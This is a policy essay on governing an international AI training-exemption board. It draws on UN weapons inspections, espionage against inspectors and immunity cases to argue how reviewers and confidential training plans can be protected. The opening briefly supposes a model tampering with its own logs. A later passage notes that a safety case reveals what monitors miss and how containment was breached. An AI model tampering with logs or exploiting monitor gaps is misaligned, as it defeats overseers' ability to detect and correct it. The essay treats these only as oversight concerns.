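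The rule against recording accidental discoveries needs an exception so that a reviewer who comes to check toxicology data can report signs that a model has tampered with its logs. Five years of secrecy may be longer than necessary for a training method that becomes obsolete in two, but it is much too short for instructions on making a pathogen. The lack of liability would also worry developers, who could lose billions of dollars if a model were stolen. Few states would agree to insure that amount, so the board has good reason not to hold checkpoints at all.

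### Reading rooms, split panels and cleared staff

The strongest protection for written material is an on-site reading room, where reviewers use computers with no outside connection and leave their notes behind. The federal court for northern California has a similar model order for patent cases, under which experts inspect an opponent's source code on a secured computer without internet access and may not copy it to other devices. The board should supply the computers and discuss the case elsewhere, so that the applicant can't listen in. A reading room can't stop reviewers from remembering what they read, though, and the most valuable secret in a plan may be a single sentence about which method worked.

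Splitting the plan among panels limits what any one person can leak. The biosecurity specialist would see the toxicology data, and the security specialist would see the network design. But this works poorly if seven reviewers vote on the whole safety case. If only two of them had seen the containment evidence, the other five votes would add almost nothing on that subject. Some flaws also appear only when the parts are read together, so at least the safety-assurance engineer and one training engineer need to read everything.

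A small cleared staff could instead read the full plan and report to the voting members. This would reduce the number of people who know the secrets, perhaps to three or four. But all seven members would then rely on the same summary, so their votes would provide little more independent judgment than a single vote. It would be better for the staff to run the data searches and prepare the files, and for the members to read the important evidence themselves.

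Penalties for leaks are necessary, but they come too late to recover a secret. Proving who leaked is often hard, because the developer's own employees know the same things. The board could give each reader a slightly different version of a document, which would identify the source of a leaked copy but not of a leaked idea. A fine may mean little to an engineer whom a rival would pay millions, and a spy may expect protection from their own government. Severe penalties for vaguely defined leaks would mostly deter honest reviewers from raising concerns.

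All voting members should read the plan in the reading room, except for material that is both dangerous and relevant to only one field, such as detailed toxicology. Two specialists in that field should read that material, so that one can check the other.

### When does redaction make a finding useless?

Redactions that hide evidence from the reviewers who vote on a plan do far more damage than redactions that hide it from the public. A reviewer who can't see the results of a containment test can't know whether containment works, so the board should treat the claim that it works as unproven. The institute may withhold a page from the reviewers, but that page then can't count in its favor.

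A published finding can remain credible after heavy redaction if someone independent has read the full version. METR's November report on Anthropic, for example, still gave its main conclusions after the company had redacted most of the best evidence, though readers have to trust METR's judgment. If a company also removed the conclusions, or forbade the evaluator to mention the redactions, readers would have no reason to believe the rest.

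Redactions can mislead readers even when each one is legitimate. Suppose the institute's facility passes seven containment tests and fails three. Describing the failures would reveal real security holes, so the institute has a good reason to redact them, but readers would then see only the seven successes. The board should always publish the totals, such as "three of ten tests failed", and withhold only the details of how the tests failed.

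Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models would be much more damaging if it applied to an exemption board. A model in training is internal by definition, and may remain so for months after training ends. During that time, the board could publish nothing about its tests of the institute's model.

A second reader could compare the board's published summary with the full decision and certify that the missing parts wouldn't lead a reasonable reader to a different conclusion. If they would, the board should rewrite the summary until it conveys the same level of risk without the secret details. For example, the board could say that an attacker with a week's access could probably copy the weights, without saying how. If even that sentence would help an attacker, the institute has a security hole that it should fix before the board lets it train anything.

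## How have intelligence services used international inspectors?

Reading rooms and secrecy agreements protect a training plan from a careless or greedy reviewer, but they offer much less protection from a government that wants the plan and helps choose the reviewers. In the 1990s, American intelligence services used a United Nations inspection body to collect information in Iraq. Newspapers disclosed this in 1999, and the disclosure helped bring about the body's closure.

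### Why UNSCOM depended on governments

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to carry out the chemical, biological and missile inspections, and assigned the nuclear inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors could go anywhere, ask to see anyone and receive intelligence from governments. Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA at the time, told Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2010) that people expected the job to be quick, because sanctions had cut off Iraq's oil income.

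Iraq instead denied having a biological weapons programme, and admitted it only in 1995. Inspectors were meant to check Iraq's statements, but their work became what Blix called "hide and seek", and the UN had few people of its own who could do it. UNSCOM relied mainly on staff whom governments lent and paid, according to the United Nations (2000) plan for its successor. Some came from intelligence work. Scott Ritter, one of its best-known inspectors, recalled in Yale-UN Oral History's *Scott Ritter* (1998) that he joined in 1991, just after leaving the US Marine Corps, where he had been an intelligence officer.

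Borrowing staff was quick and cheap, and few people outside governments knew how to find a hidden weapons programme. But borrowed inspectors had two employers. In 1991 American team leaders reported their findings straight to Washington, until UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, stopped this. Teams also travelled through an American base in Bahrain, where they were briefed before each inspection and debriefed afterwards. Blix thought this unwise, and the IAEA did not use the base.

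### The eavesdropping UNSCOM approved

UNSCOM concluded that the Iraqi units hiding the weapons were the same ones that guarded President Saddam Hussein. In 1996 Ekéus approved missions in which inspectors recorded those units' radio communications. UNSCOM couldn't decode the recordings, so it gave them to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. This account comes from a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999, which Klevnas reposted in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*

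UNSCOM soon lost control of the results. *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role* (Gellman, 1999) reported that Ekéus complained to the head of the CIA in a September 1996 memo that UNSCOM had carried out three such missions and had been "denied access to the data". In March 1998 the United States took over the operation. It allowed only Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekéus, and Butler's American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to see what it collected. UNSCOM could not verify American officials' account, which was that they passed on everything relevant to banned weapons and kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise the Iraqi government but had proved of little use.

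The story became public on 6 January 1999, when Gellman reported in the Washington Post that Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, had evidence he considered convincing that inspectors had helped American efforts to undermine the Iraqi government. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999), in the Boston Globe, described an operation to track Saddam Hussein's movements. Annan's spokesman replied the same day that "we have only rumours" (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence*, 1999).

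*'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) quotes Butler as saying, "Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not." James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, said that the United States had never worked with anyone at UNSCOM "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Within two days, American officials had confirmed the eavesdropping to the Post and called the additional intelligence a bonus.

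These statements contradict each other less than they seem to, because the officials conceded a result without saying it was the purpose, which is what Rubin denied. Ekéus had foreseen that result. In early 1997 he told members of the Security Council that the search for weapons might also help somebody track Saddam Hussein.

When Ritter resigned in August 1998, he accused the United States of withholding intelligence from UNSCOM. American officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter. By February 1999 he was alleging that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM since 1992. IPS's *No Signs of Thaw on Iraq* (1999) reported that he also alleged the United States had placed spies on inspection teams. Both complaints could be true, since a government that controls intelligence collection can take what it wants and withhold what the inspectors need.

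### The operation UNSCOM apparently did not know about

On 2 March, Gellman (1999) made a more serious allegation in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*. He reported that for three years American services had also used UNSCOM as cover to listen to ordinary Iraqi military communications. The agents were technicians the United States had lent to install and maintain monitoring equipment. Gellman's sources said the CIA told Duelfer about this operation but kept it from both chairmen. The intelligence had almost nothing to do with banned weapons, and one inspector remarked that UNSCOM had no interest in the "troop rotation policy" of an Iraqi army corps.

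Ekéus found the report hard to believe, because Iraqi technicians often took the equipment apart and should have noticed anything odd. Butler told associates that if it was true, he and Ekéus had been "played for suckers". Rubin would neither confirm nor deny it. A White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

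Ekéus later became more critical. In July 2002 he publicly accused the United States and other countries of manipulating UNSCOM for their own ends, including by seeking information about Saddam Hussein's whereabouts, BBC News reported. Within weeks, Iraq's ambassador used the accusation in a letter to the UN, saying that Ekéus had confirmed American spying (Aldouri, 2002, *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq*).

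| Claim | Main evidence | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors recorded Iraqi security communications in 1996 and 1997 | Ekéus's memo; American and UN officials | Confirmed |
| The United States took over this work in 1998 and kept part of the results | American officials | Confirmed, though they called the extra intelligence a by-product |
| Some inspectors came from intelligence services and served two masters | Blix's testimony | Credible, but Blix did not know how often it happened |
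| American services ran a separate operation behind UNSCOM's back | Anonymous officials and documents, reported by Gellman | Detailed but never officially confirmed |
| The intelligence helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes of December 1998 | Press reports citing sources in Annan's office | Unproven |
| France and Russia also used inspectors as spies | An allegation in the press | Unproven |

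The claim about targets comes from the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, and the one about France and Russia comes from Vest and Madsen (1999), who also noted that the newspapers' accounts of the American role were inconsistent.

American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control but went ahead because the stakes in Iraq were high and discovery seemed unlikely. They were wrong about discovery. By May 1997, according to Gellman's sources, an Iranian agent in Baghdad had told Tehran that the Americans seemed to be listening from the UN's headquarters there. A government that wants to exploit an exemption board will probably make the same calculation and may be just as overconfident.

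### What the affair did to inspections

Iraq had already stopped the inspections before the disclosures. It banned inspections in August 1998 and routine monitoring in October. UNSCOM withdrew its staff on 16 December, just before the American and British air strikes, and the first articles appeared three weeks later.

The disclosures made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Iraq had accused it of espionage for years, and much of the world now had reason to agree. Butler, whom Russia and China already disliked, announced in February that he would not seek another term. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, and about two-thirds of its professional staff had left by the following April, taking their knowledge with them. Inspectors did not work in Iraq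 again until 27 November 2002, almost four years after they had left.

It is hard to tell how much of that gap the spying caused, because Iraq also objected to the sanctions and air strikes, and the Council's members disagreed about both. But fear of spying may have made Iraq less cooperative even before 1999. Blix suggested in The Nation's *Blix Not Bombs* that the Iraqis knew some inspectors had described military sites to their home governments, which might later bomb those sites.

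### How UNMOVIC changed the rules

A panel under Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, proposed most of the reforms. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) recommended that the UN employ inspectors directly where it could, buy its monitoring equipment independently, and make its relationship with intelligence providers "one-way only". The panel still considered information from governments essential.

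The Security Council adopted much of this in Resolution 1284, by eleven votes to none. Russia, China, France and Malaysia abstained, as Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* records. The resolution created the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which Blix led from March 2000. The resolution and the organisational plan that Blix wrote to carry it out departed from UNSCOM's arrangements in four main ways:

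- Most staff worked for the UN, which also paid them. The UN Charter forbids such employees to take instructions from any government. Governments could lend unpaid experts only in special circumstances, with Blix's express approval.
- The money came from Iraq's own oil sales under a UN programme, so UNMOVIC did not depend on donations from interested governments.
- Intelligence could enter only through Blix or one small office, whose head judged how useful it was and shared sensitive items only with people Blix named.
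- UNMOVIC gave governments no intelligence in return. Staff could ask a provider to clarify a tip, or indicate what kind of information would help.

Blix also moved the inspectors' transit base from Bahrain to Cyprus. UNMOVIC could buy satellite images commercially, which had not been possible in the early 1990s, so it relied a little less on American and French ones.

### How far did the reforms work?

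UNMOVIC had far less trouble with access than UNSCOM. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix reported after about 300 inspections at more than 230 sites that Iraq had let his teams into every site they wanted to see, and promptly in all but one case. The reforms can't fully explain this, because Blix thought Iraq had readmitted inspectors mainly out of fear of the American military build-up. But UNMOVIC seems to have had no scandal like UNSCOM's.

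The one-way rule was less strict in practice than on paper. Blix told the inquiry that UNMOVIC probably did tell intelligence services whether it had found anything at the sites they had suggested. He said a rigid official would have made them wait for the report to the Security Council, but he considered the flexibility reasonable. Services need this feedback to improve their tips, but it gave a few governments information before the rest of the Council.

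A UN contract also can't guarantee loyalty. The Institute for Public Accuracy quotes a Reuters report in which Blix conceded that he could not rule out spies on his team, though he would order out any he discovered. Under the contract, a government no longer openly pays an inspector and expects a report, but it can still do so secretly.

The reforms did little about false intelligence. In one case tips led UNMOVIC to a set of documents, but Iraq turned out to have no stocks of banned weapons in March 2003. Blix said in a speech to the Carnegie Endowment (2004) that he had grown more sceptical of the American and British evidence. UNMOVIC's independence made its findings more credible but could not make governments act on them, and the invasion went ahead despite Blix's doubts.

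### Spying on the inspectors themselves

Governments can also spy on inspectors. In February 2004 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported, citing intelligence sources, that the United States and its allies had obtained transcripts of mobile phone calls Blix made from Iraq. Blix had suspected such surveillance but had no proof, and no government confirmed the report.

There is somewhat better evidence that the United States spied on Mohamed ElBaradei, who succeeded Blix at the IAEA. In December 2004 the Washington Post reported that the Bush administration had dozens of intercepted calls between ElBaradei and Iranian diplomats, and was studying them for reasons to remove him. Its sources were American officials, some of whom had read the transcripts and said they showed no misconduct. The administration did not publicly confirm the report. The IAEA's spokesman said the agency had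 always assumed such things happened. The IAEA's board gave ElBaradei another term in 2005. An exemption board's chair should expect similar surveillance, especially after refusing a powerful applicant.

The best-documented case is an attempt to break into the computer network of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. In April 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside its headquarters in The Hague with equipment for doing so. The OPCW was then working on the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in England and on a suspected chemical attack in Syria, and Russia had a strong interest in both. The Netherlands expelled the men and later published their passports and photographs of the equipment. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the visit a routine trip, which is hard to reconcile with the equipment.

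The governments in these cases did not need help from anyone on the inspection body's staff, so rules about who may work there would not have helped. An exemption board would need good computer security as well as such rules.

### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran accuses the IAEA of letting confidential information reach its enemies. In June 2025 Iranian media published documents that they said came from a trove taken from Israel and showed "full cooperation" between Israel and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, according to Iran International's *Iranian media says alleged document trove points to Israel-IAEA collusion* (2025). Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* reported that Iranian sources also said Iran's confidential letters to the agency had been passed to Israel.

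Two Israeli outlets were unconvinced, though neither is a neutral source. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) found no concrete evidence in the first batch. The Jerusalem Post saw the leak as an attempt to discredit Grossi just as the IAEA's board was about to condemn Iran. The board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. That sequence made the accusation persuasive to many Iranians, but it doesn't show that the IAEA supplied any targets.

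Grossi had made the reverse accusation a few days earlier. He said the agency had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had obtained and analysed confidential IAEA documents some years before, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025).

The dispute has continued in 2026. Iran vowed legal action over a leaked IAEA report (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*). In September, Iran said that breaches of confidentiality at the agency had helped saboteurs attack its nuclear facilities (IRNA, Iran's state news agency, *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage*, 2026). In November, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, accused Grossi of passing information to the country's enemies (Prensa Latina, *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries*, 2026). By the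 end of that month, Iran was still rejecting the agency's demands for inspections (Deccan Chronicle, *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes*, 2026).

Iran does not seem to have published proof that anyone at the IAEA gave Israel anything. If Israel did have the letters, a disloyal official could have leaked them, Israel could have spied on the agency, or a friendly government that had received them legitimately could have passed them on. Each route would need a different remedy. But a state that wants to keep inspectors out can use the accusation whether or not it is true, and the memory of UNSCOM makes the accusation easier to believe. An exemption board could better defend itself against such accusations if it let an auditor whom both sides accepted examine its log of who had read each document.

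### What would a spy want from an exemption board?

A spy on the board could obtain two kinds of valuable information about the medical institute. The more obvious is its training method. If efficiency triples each year, the rate MIRI cites, a rival that obtained a method one year ahead of its own could do the work of 3 × 10^24 FLOP while staying at the treaty's ceiling of 10^24. Such a method would be worth more during a moratorium than it is now, because nobody could use more chips instead. It could be worth billions of dollars to a company, and armed forces would want it too if it also improved models that write software or plan operations.

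The safety case itself is also worth stealing. It describes how attackers got into the institute's facility during tests, what its monitors miss and who can shut down the run, all of which a thief or saboteur could use.

Only a few states, most obviously the United States and China, have the chips and engineers to use a stolen method to train a very large model. These states also have the most qualified reviewers to offer, so the board would have to draw heavily on the countries it most needs to guard against. UNSCOM had the same problem, because the government that gave it the most help also had the most use for what its inspectors saw. Smaller states could still steal a method to sell it or trade it for a favour.

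A rule that limits reviewers to relevant information would help an AI board less than it helped in Iraq. An honest UNSCOM inspector could ignore troop movements because they had nothing to do with the inspector's task. In a training plan, the details a board needs to judge whether a run is safe are often the ones a rival most wants. Since the board has to see those details, it has to limit how many people have access to them.

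The board also has to watch its technicians. In Gellman's account, the hidden operation depended on people who maintained equipment, while chairmen and inspectors did not know about it. Whoever runs the computers in the board's reading room could see every plan that passes through. The board should supply the computers and employ the people who maintain them, and specialists from rival countries should inspect the machines together.

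If developers expect the board to leak, some will train in secret instead of applying. Espionage could therefore weaken the moratorium even if no rival used what it stole.

### Taking tips from intelligence services

The board would still need intelligence from governments, because applicants can lie. Suppose the institute states honestly that its run needs 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP but hides a second, larger project. At the speeds given earlier for H100 chips, it could finish the declared run in three months with about 2,300 of them. If it had secretly acquired 23,000, its application might still look perfect, and a foreign intelligence service might be the only outsider that knew about the extra chips. Good inspectors are not always enough. UNSCOM suspected for years that Iraq had a biological weapons programme but could not prove it.

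An applicant's government will not trust a board that works closely with a rival's spies, and the rival may be wrong or lying. Suppose 5% of applications are false, and a careful intelligence service flags 80% of the false ones and 10% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 applications, it would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 95, so a flagged application would have only a 30% chance of being false. If a hostile rival's service still flagged 80% of the false applications but also flagged 30% of the honest ones, that chance would fall to 12%.

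A tip should therefore prompt the board to investigate, never to refuse a request outright. If the board heard about the extra chips, it could ask the institute for its purchase records and send inspectors to count the chips. An institute with nothing to hide could answer within days, but if it refused, the board would turn down its request, as it must with any request it can't examine. The voting members would judge what the inspectors found and would not need to know which government had sent the tip.

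UNMOVIC's single point of entry for tips is worth copying, with a log of every tip and every conversation about it. Any state in the treaty should be able to send tips, so that the board does not hear only from the two or three largest services. The board should also run the same basic checks on every applicant. The IAEA defended this approach when critics asked why it spent more time on Canada than on Libya. Blix compared its inspectors to airport staff, who search everyone the same way. He later accepted that the agency also had to use its judgement about each country. The board could do this by using tips to decide when to add checks to the standard ones.

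It is harder to decide what to tell the government that sent the tip. Under the strict rule, the board tells it nothing until every state in the treaty receives the decision. Blix's looser practice would probably bring the board more and better tips. But a reply such as "we found the chips" confirms a secret about the applicant's facility to the government most likely to exploit it, and even a request for clarification can reveal what the board has seen. That risk may have been acceptable for a factory in Iraq, but a board that handles training methods should keep to the strict rule, even if it receives fewer tips.

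The board can make up part of the loss with information from outside the intelligence services. Satellite images are sold commercially, chip makers know whom they supply, and electricity companies know how much power a data centre draws. The treaty could oblige companies to give the board these records for every large site, whether or not its owner has applied to train anything. The records would not reveal what the institute was training, but they would make it hard to hide 20,000 undeclared chips.

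## Can oaths and immunities protect reviewers from their own governments?

A government that wants a particular decision may find it easier to frighten one of its own citizens on the board than to spy on everyone. Suppose the biosecurity specialist thinks the board should reject the medical institute's request, but the specialist's government wants it approved. The government could prosecute the specialist, refuse them a passport, or stop universities at home from hiring them again. International law gives reviewers real protection against prosecution, some against travel bans, and almost none against being kept out of work.

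### What the oath adds

Under Article 100 of the United Nations Charter, the Secretary-General and the UN's staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government. Staff personally accept this duty by signing an Oath of Office, which the United Nations' *Duties, Obligations and Privileges* describes as a promise to act "with the interests of the United Nations only in view". Under the same article, every member state promises not to try to influence the Secretary-General or the staff.

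Article 100 does not mention experts on mission, who perform a task for the UN without being its officials. Under the UN's *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002), these experts' responsibilities are also "exclusively international", and they make a similar written declaration before the Secretary-General or a representative.

An oath gives a reviewer a respectable reason to refuse instructions from their government, and gives the board clear grounds to dismiss a member who follows them. But Article 100 of the UN Charter sets no penalty for a government that breaks its promise not to influence UN staff. A reviewer's duties at home may also conflict with the oath. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens to support intelligence work, and Americans with security clearances sign secrecy agreements that outlast their jobs. At UNSCOM, an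 oath alone would have done little to protect staff who were on loan from their governments and still paid by them.

### Delegates, officials and experts

The United Nations (1946) Convention on Privileges and Immunities protects three groups of people in different ways.

| | State delegate | UN official | Expert on mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits and prosecutions over official words and acts | Immune | Immune | Immune |
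| Does this hold against the person's own state? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Arrest for other reasons | Immune while working abroad | Only the most senior are immune | Immune during the mission |
| Family | Spouse exempt from immigration limits | Spouse and dependants exempt, with help to get home in a crisis | No specific protection |
| Who can waive immunity | The state represented | The Secretary-General | The Secretary-General |

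The second row matters most for an exemption board. Under Section 15 of the Convention, delegates cannot claim immunity against the state they represent or the state they are nationals of. This is reasonable, because a delegate's immunity exists to protect one government from another. But it leaves a government free to punish a delegate who disobeys, which is one more reason to keep delegates out of the safety vote.

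Section 22, which covers experts on mission, contains no such exception. It grants experts whatever privileges they need to do their work independently, including immunity from "legal process of every kind" for what they say, write or do on the mission. That immunity continues after the mission ends.

A reviewer could lose this protection through a careless appointment. Section 16 counts the "technical experts" of a delegation as representatives of the state. If a government listed the biosecurity specialist as a technical expert in its delegation, the specialist would have no immunity against that government, however independent their scientific judgement. The treaty should therefore specify that everyone who judges safety serves in a personal capacity, even if a government nominated them.

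Officials also pay no tax on their UN salaries and are exempt from national service, but Section 22 lists neither benefit for experts. A government could try to draft a young reviewer into the army, and the board would have to argue that the general promise of independence forbids it.

The Convention covers the UN, so a board created by a separate AI treaty would not get these immunities automatically. Its drafters could copy Section 22 and add that the immunity holds against a reviewer's own state, a question the International Court of Justice has already had to settle.

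### Mazilu: the expert who could not leave Romania

Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian lawyer, sat on a UN sub-commission on discrimination and minorities, which asked him in 1985 to write a report on human rights and youth. When the sub-commission met in August 1987, neither Mazilu nor the report had arrived. Romania's mission said he was in hospital after a heart attack.

Mazilu's letters, summarised in the International Court of Justice's *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22, of the Convention* (1989), gave a different account. He wrote that he was willing to travel to Geneva, but the authorities refused him a permit. He also wrote that they had made him retire from his government posts and that a foreign ministry commission had asked him to give up the report "voluntarily". In *First person*, Mazilu says that the illness was a cover story and that he was detained because the report covered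 abuses in Romania.

In May 1989 the UN's Economic and Social Council asked the Court whether Section 22 applied to Mazilu. Romania argued that a rapporteur's occasional work did not make someone an expert on mission, and that immunity began only when the expert left on a journey for the mission. If the Court had accepted the second argument, a government could have kept an expert from ever becoming immune by refusing an exit permit.

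The Court ruled unanimously in December 1989 that Section 22 did apply. It held that a mission is a task, whether or not it involves travel. The judges explained that Section 15 has no equivalent for experts because their immunity exists to protect the UN's independence, which every state must respect, including the expert's own state. A state is exempt only if it validly entered a reservation to Section 22, a formal statement on joining the treaty that it does not accept that section.

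Romania had made a reservation to a different clause, Section 30, which sends disputes to the Court and makes its opinion decisive. The reservation did not stop the case, because the Council had asked for non-binding advice under its separate power in the UN Charter.

The opinion came 28 months after Mazilu missed the meeting. The Court was not asked to decide whether Romania had violated his immunity, and it did not order his release, although the United Nations' *Dumitru Mazilu, of Romania, Elected Chairman of UNCITRAL* (1998) says that it asked Romania to free him. A week after the opinion, a revolution overthrew the government. Mazilu became Romania's vice-president and later an ambassador, and in 1998 he chaired the UN's commission on trade law.

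The UN circulated the report in July 1989, before the Court ruled, with a 19-page addendum on Romania (Mazilu, 1989, *Report on human rights and youth*). Mazilu had sent it secretly, so the mission depended more on his courage and a smuggling route than on the Convention. A reviewer in the same position could perhaps smuggle out an opinion, but could not attend the discussion or question the applicant.

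### Cumaraswamy: sued for $112 million

A company can also sue an expert in the courts of the expert's own country. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. In November 1995 a British magazine published an interview in which he commented on Malaysian court cases. Companies and a lawyer responded with four defamation suits in Malaysia, claiming a total of 280 million Malaysian dollars (about $112 million).

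Secretary-General Kofi Annan certified that Cumaraswamy had spoken as part of the UN mission and was therefore immune. Malaysia's foreign minister gave the trial court a certificate that did not mention Annan's finding and in effect left the court to decide on immunity for itself. The judge dismissed Annan's note as "an opinion", refused to stop the case, and ordered Cumaraswamy to pay costs.

The International Court of Justice's *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999) held, by 14 votes to one, that Section 22 made Cumaraswamy immune for what he said in the interview, noting that rapporteurs commonly speak to the press about their work. By 13 votes to two, the Court held that the Malaysian government should have told its courts about Annan's finding. The Court also held that the Malaysian courts should have settled the question of immunity before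 anything else, and that Cumaraswamy should not have to bear any costs they imposed.

The UN had wanted the Court to rule that only the Secretary-General could decide whether an expert had acted within a mission. The Court instead held that the Secretary-General's finding creates a presumption, which national courts can set aside only for "the most compelling reasons".

Malaysia had made no reservation to Section 30, so it had to accept the opinion as decisive. The government passed the opinion on, but a High Court registrar held that it did not bind the court, according to Malaysiakini's *Param's UN immunity appeal judgment postponed*. In July 2000 a High Court judge struck out one suit but refused to award Cumaraswamy costs. The International Commission of Jurists' *ICJ welcomes decision to uphold immunity of UN Special Rapporteur* (2000) called this refusal partisan. The other plaintiffs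 withdrew their suits in 2001, more than five years after the interview, according to Malaysiakini's *Last of defamation suits against UN Special Rapporteur to be withdrawn*.

Cumaraswamy won and kept the UN post, but few engineers would volunteer for a board if they expected the same treatment. The medical institute could bring a similar suit if a reviewer found that its containment would fail and the finding became public and scared off investors. The treaty should require courts to halt such a suit as soon as the board certifies that the reviewer was doing the board's work. The board should also pay the reviewer's lawyers from the first day and recover the money from the state later. Reviewers should leave press interviews to a spokesperson, because a court is more likely to question whether interviews are part of a reviewer's job.

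### Loyalty investigations of UN staff

Article 100 failed to protect UN staff in its first serious test, in New York. In 1952 a federal grand jury and a Senate subcommittee questioned American employees of the UN about communism. Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed some of those who refused to answer. In January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of Americans who worked for the UN or wanted to, and had the results sent to the Secretary-General. The United States did not join the 1946 Convention until 1970, so the staff could not have relied on it against their own government.

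They could appeal to the UN's Administrative Tribunal, which heard employment disputes. In 1953 it ruled for 11 of the 21 dismissed employees who had brought cases, and the compensation came to about $180,000. The United States objected to paying, and the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it could refuse. In 1954 the Court answered, by nine votes to three, that it could not. The employees received the compensation but were not reinstated.

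Lie dismissed the staff, although he headed the organisation that was supposed to protect them. He needed the cooperation of the United States, the UN's host and largest funder. An exemption board's chair could depend on a government in a similar way, so the chair should have no power to dismiss a reviewer.

### The removal of José Bustani

The head of an organisation can be just as vulnerable. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first Director-General of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. In 2000 its member states reappointed him unopposed for a second term, due to end in 2005. In 2002 the United States accused him of mismanagement and campaigned for his removal. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, because inspections there could have weakened the case for an invasion.

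In April 2002 the OPCW's member states voted to dismiss Bustani by 48 to seven, with 43 abstentions. The International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears complaints from the staff of many international bodies, found the dismissal unlawful in July 2003. By then the OPCW had a new head and the United States had invaded Iraq. In Judgment 2232, the tribunal criticised the vague reasons for the decision and warned that officials whom states can dismiss at will are open to political pressure. It awarded Bustani his pay for the rest of his term and €50,000 in moral damages.

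Only 48 of the 98 states that took part voted to remove Bustani, but because abstentions didn't count, those 48 made up 87% of the votes cast, well above a two-thirds majority. A rule requiring a majority of all those present would have kept him in office. A board's charter should therefore count abstentions as votes against removal. It should also let a tribunal suspend a dismissal while it hears the case, since compensation a year later doesn't undo a more compliant successor's decisions.

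### Sanctions by other states

A reviewer may also need protection from a foreign government. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC). The court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister and had earlier opened an investigation that could cover American personnel in Afghanistan. By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned three of the court's prosecutors and eight of its 18 judges, none of them American.

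In July 2025 the United States also sanctioned Francesca Albanese, an Italian lawyer and the UN's special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories. American officials objected to her cooperation with the ICC and to her letters accusing companies, including large American ones, of complicity in abuses. A board that refused a large American developer's request could expect a similar complaint.

These sanctions freeze any assets in the United States, bar entry, and forbid American companies to do business with the sanctioned person. Nicolas Guillou, a French ICC judge, told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his hotel booking in France. Banks outside the United States often refuse to serve sanctioned people too, because the banks need access to dollars.

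It is unclear how far Section 22 covers the freezing of an expert's bank account. A government can argue that a freeze is an administrative measure and not "legal process". The better reading is probably that an expert who can't use a bank lacks what they need to work independently, but making that argument won't restore access to the account. A state outside the AI treaty would have made no promises to the board.

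The treaty's members could promise never to sanction a reviewer over a decision, and could require at least one bank in each country to keep serving reviewers whom anyone else sanctions. The board also needs to avoid relying on suppliers from one powerful state, because it could lose its computers, cloud storage and AI assistant in a day if they all came from there. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the ICC's chief prosecutor had lost access to a Microsoft email account, though Microsoft said it had not suspended its services to the court.

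### Reservations, waivers and pressure at home

After Mazilu's case, states could still limit Section 22 by reservation. The United States has used reservations to keep the right to tax and conscript its own nationals who work for the UN. China has a reservation to Section 30, as Romania did, so it has not agreed in advance to treat the Court's opinion as decisive. An AI treaty could forbid reservations, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its articles. That might make some states slower to sign, but a reviewer without immunity at home is of little use to the board.

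Rules for waiving immunity are harder to get right. Under Section 23, the Secretary-General must waive an expert's immunity if the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN. The board needs a similar rule. A reviewer who sold the institute's weights to a rival could not plausibly claim to have acted for the board, but immunity from arrest would still delay the police. However, a government could invent a crime and press whoever decides on waivers to lift a reviewer's immunity. Three judges from different countries, with no role in the board's cases, should therefore make that decision and publish their reasons.

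Families have less protection than reviewers. Mazilu complained of strong pressure on his family, and Judge Evensen argued in a separate opinion that Section 22 must to a reasonable extent cover relatives too. The Court did not adopt that view. Even if it had, a government could still deny a brother a promotion or a daughter a university place without giving a reason that anyone could challenge. The board could help spouses and children move abroad, but not everyone a reviewer cares about.

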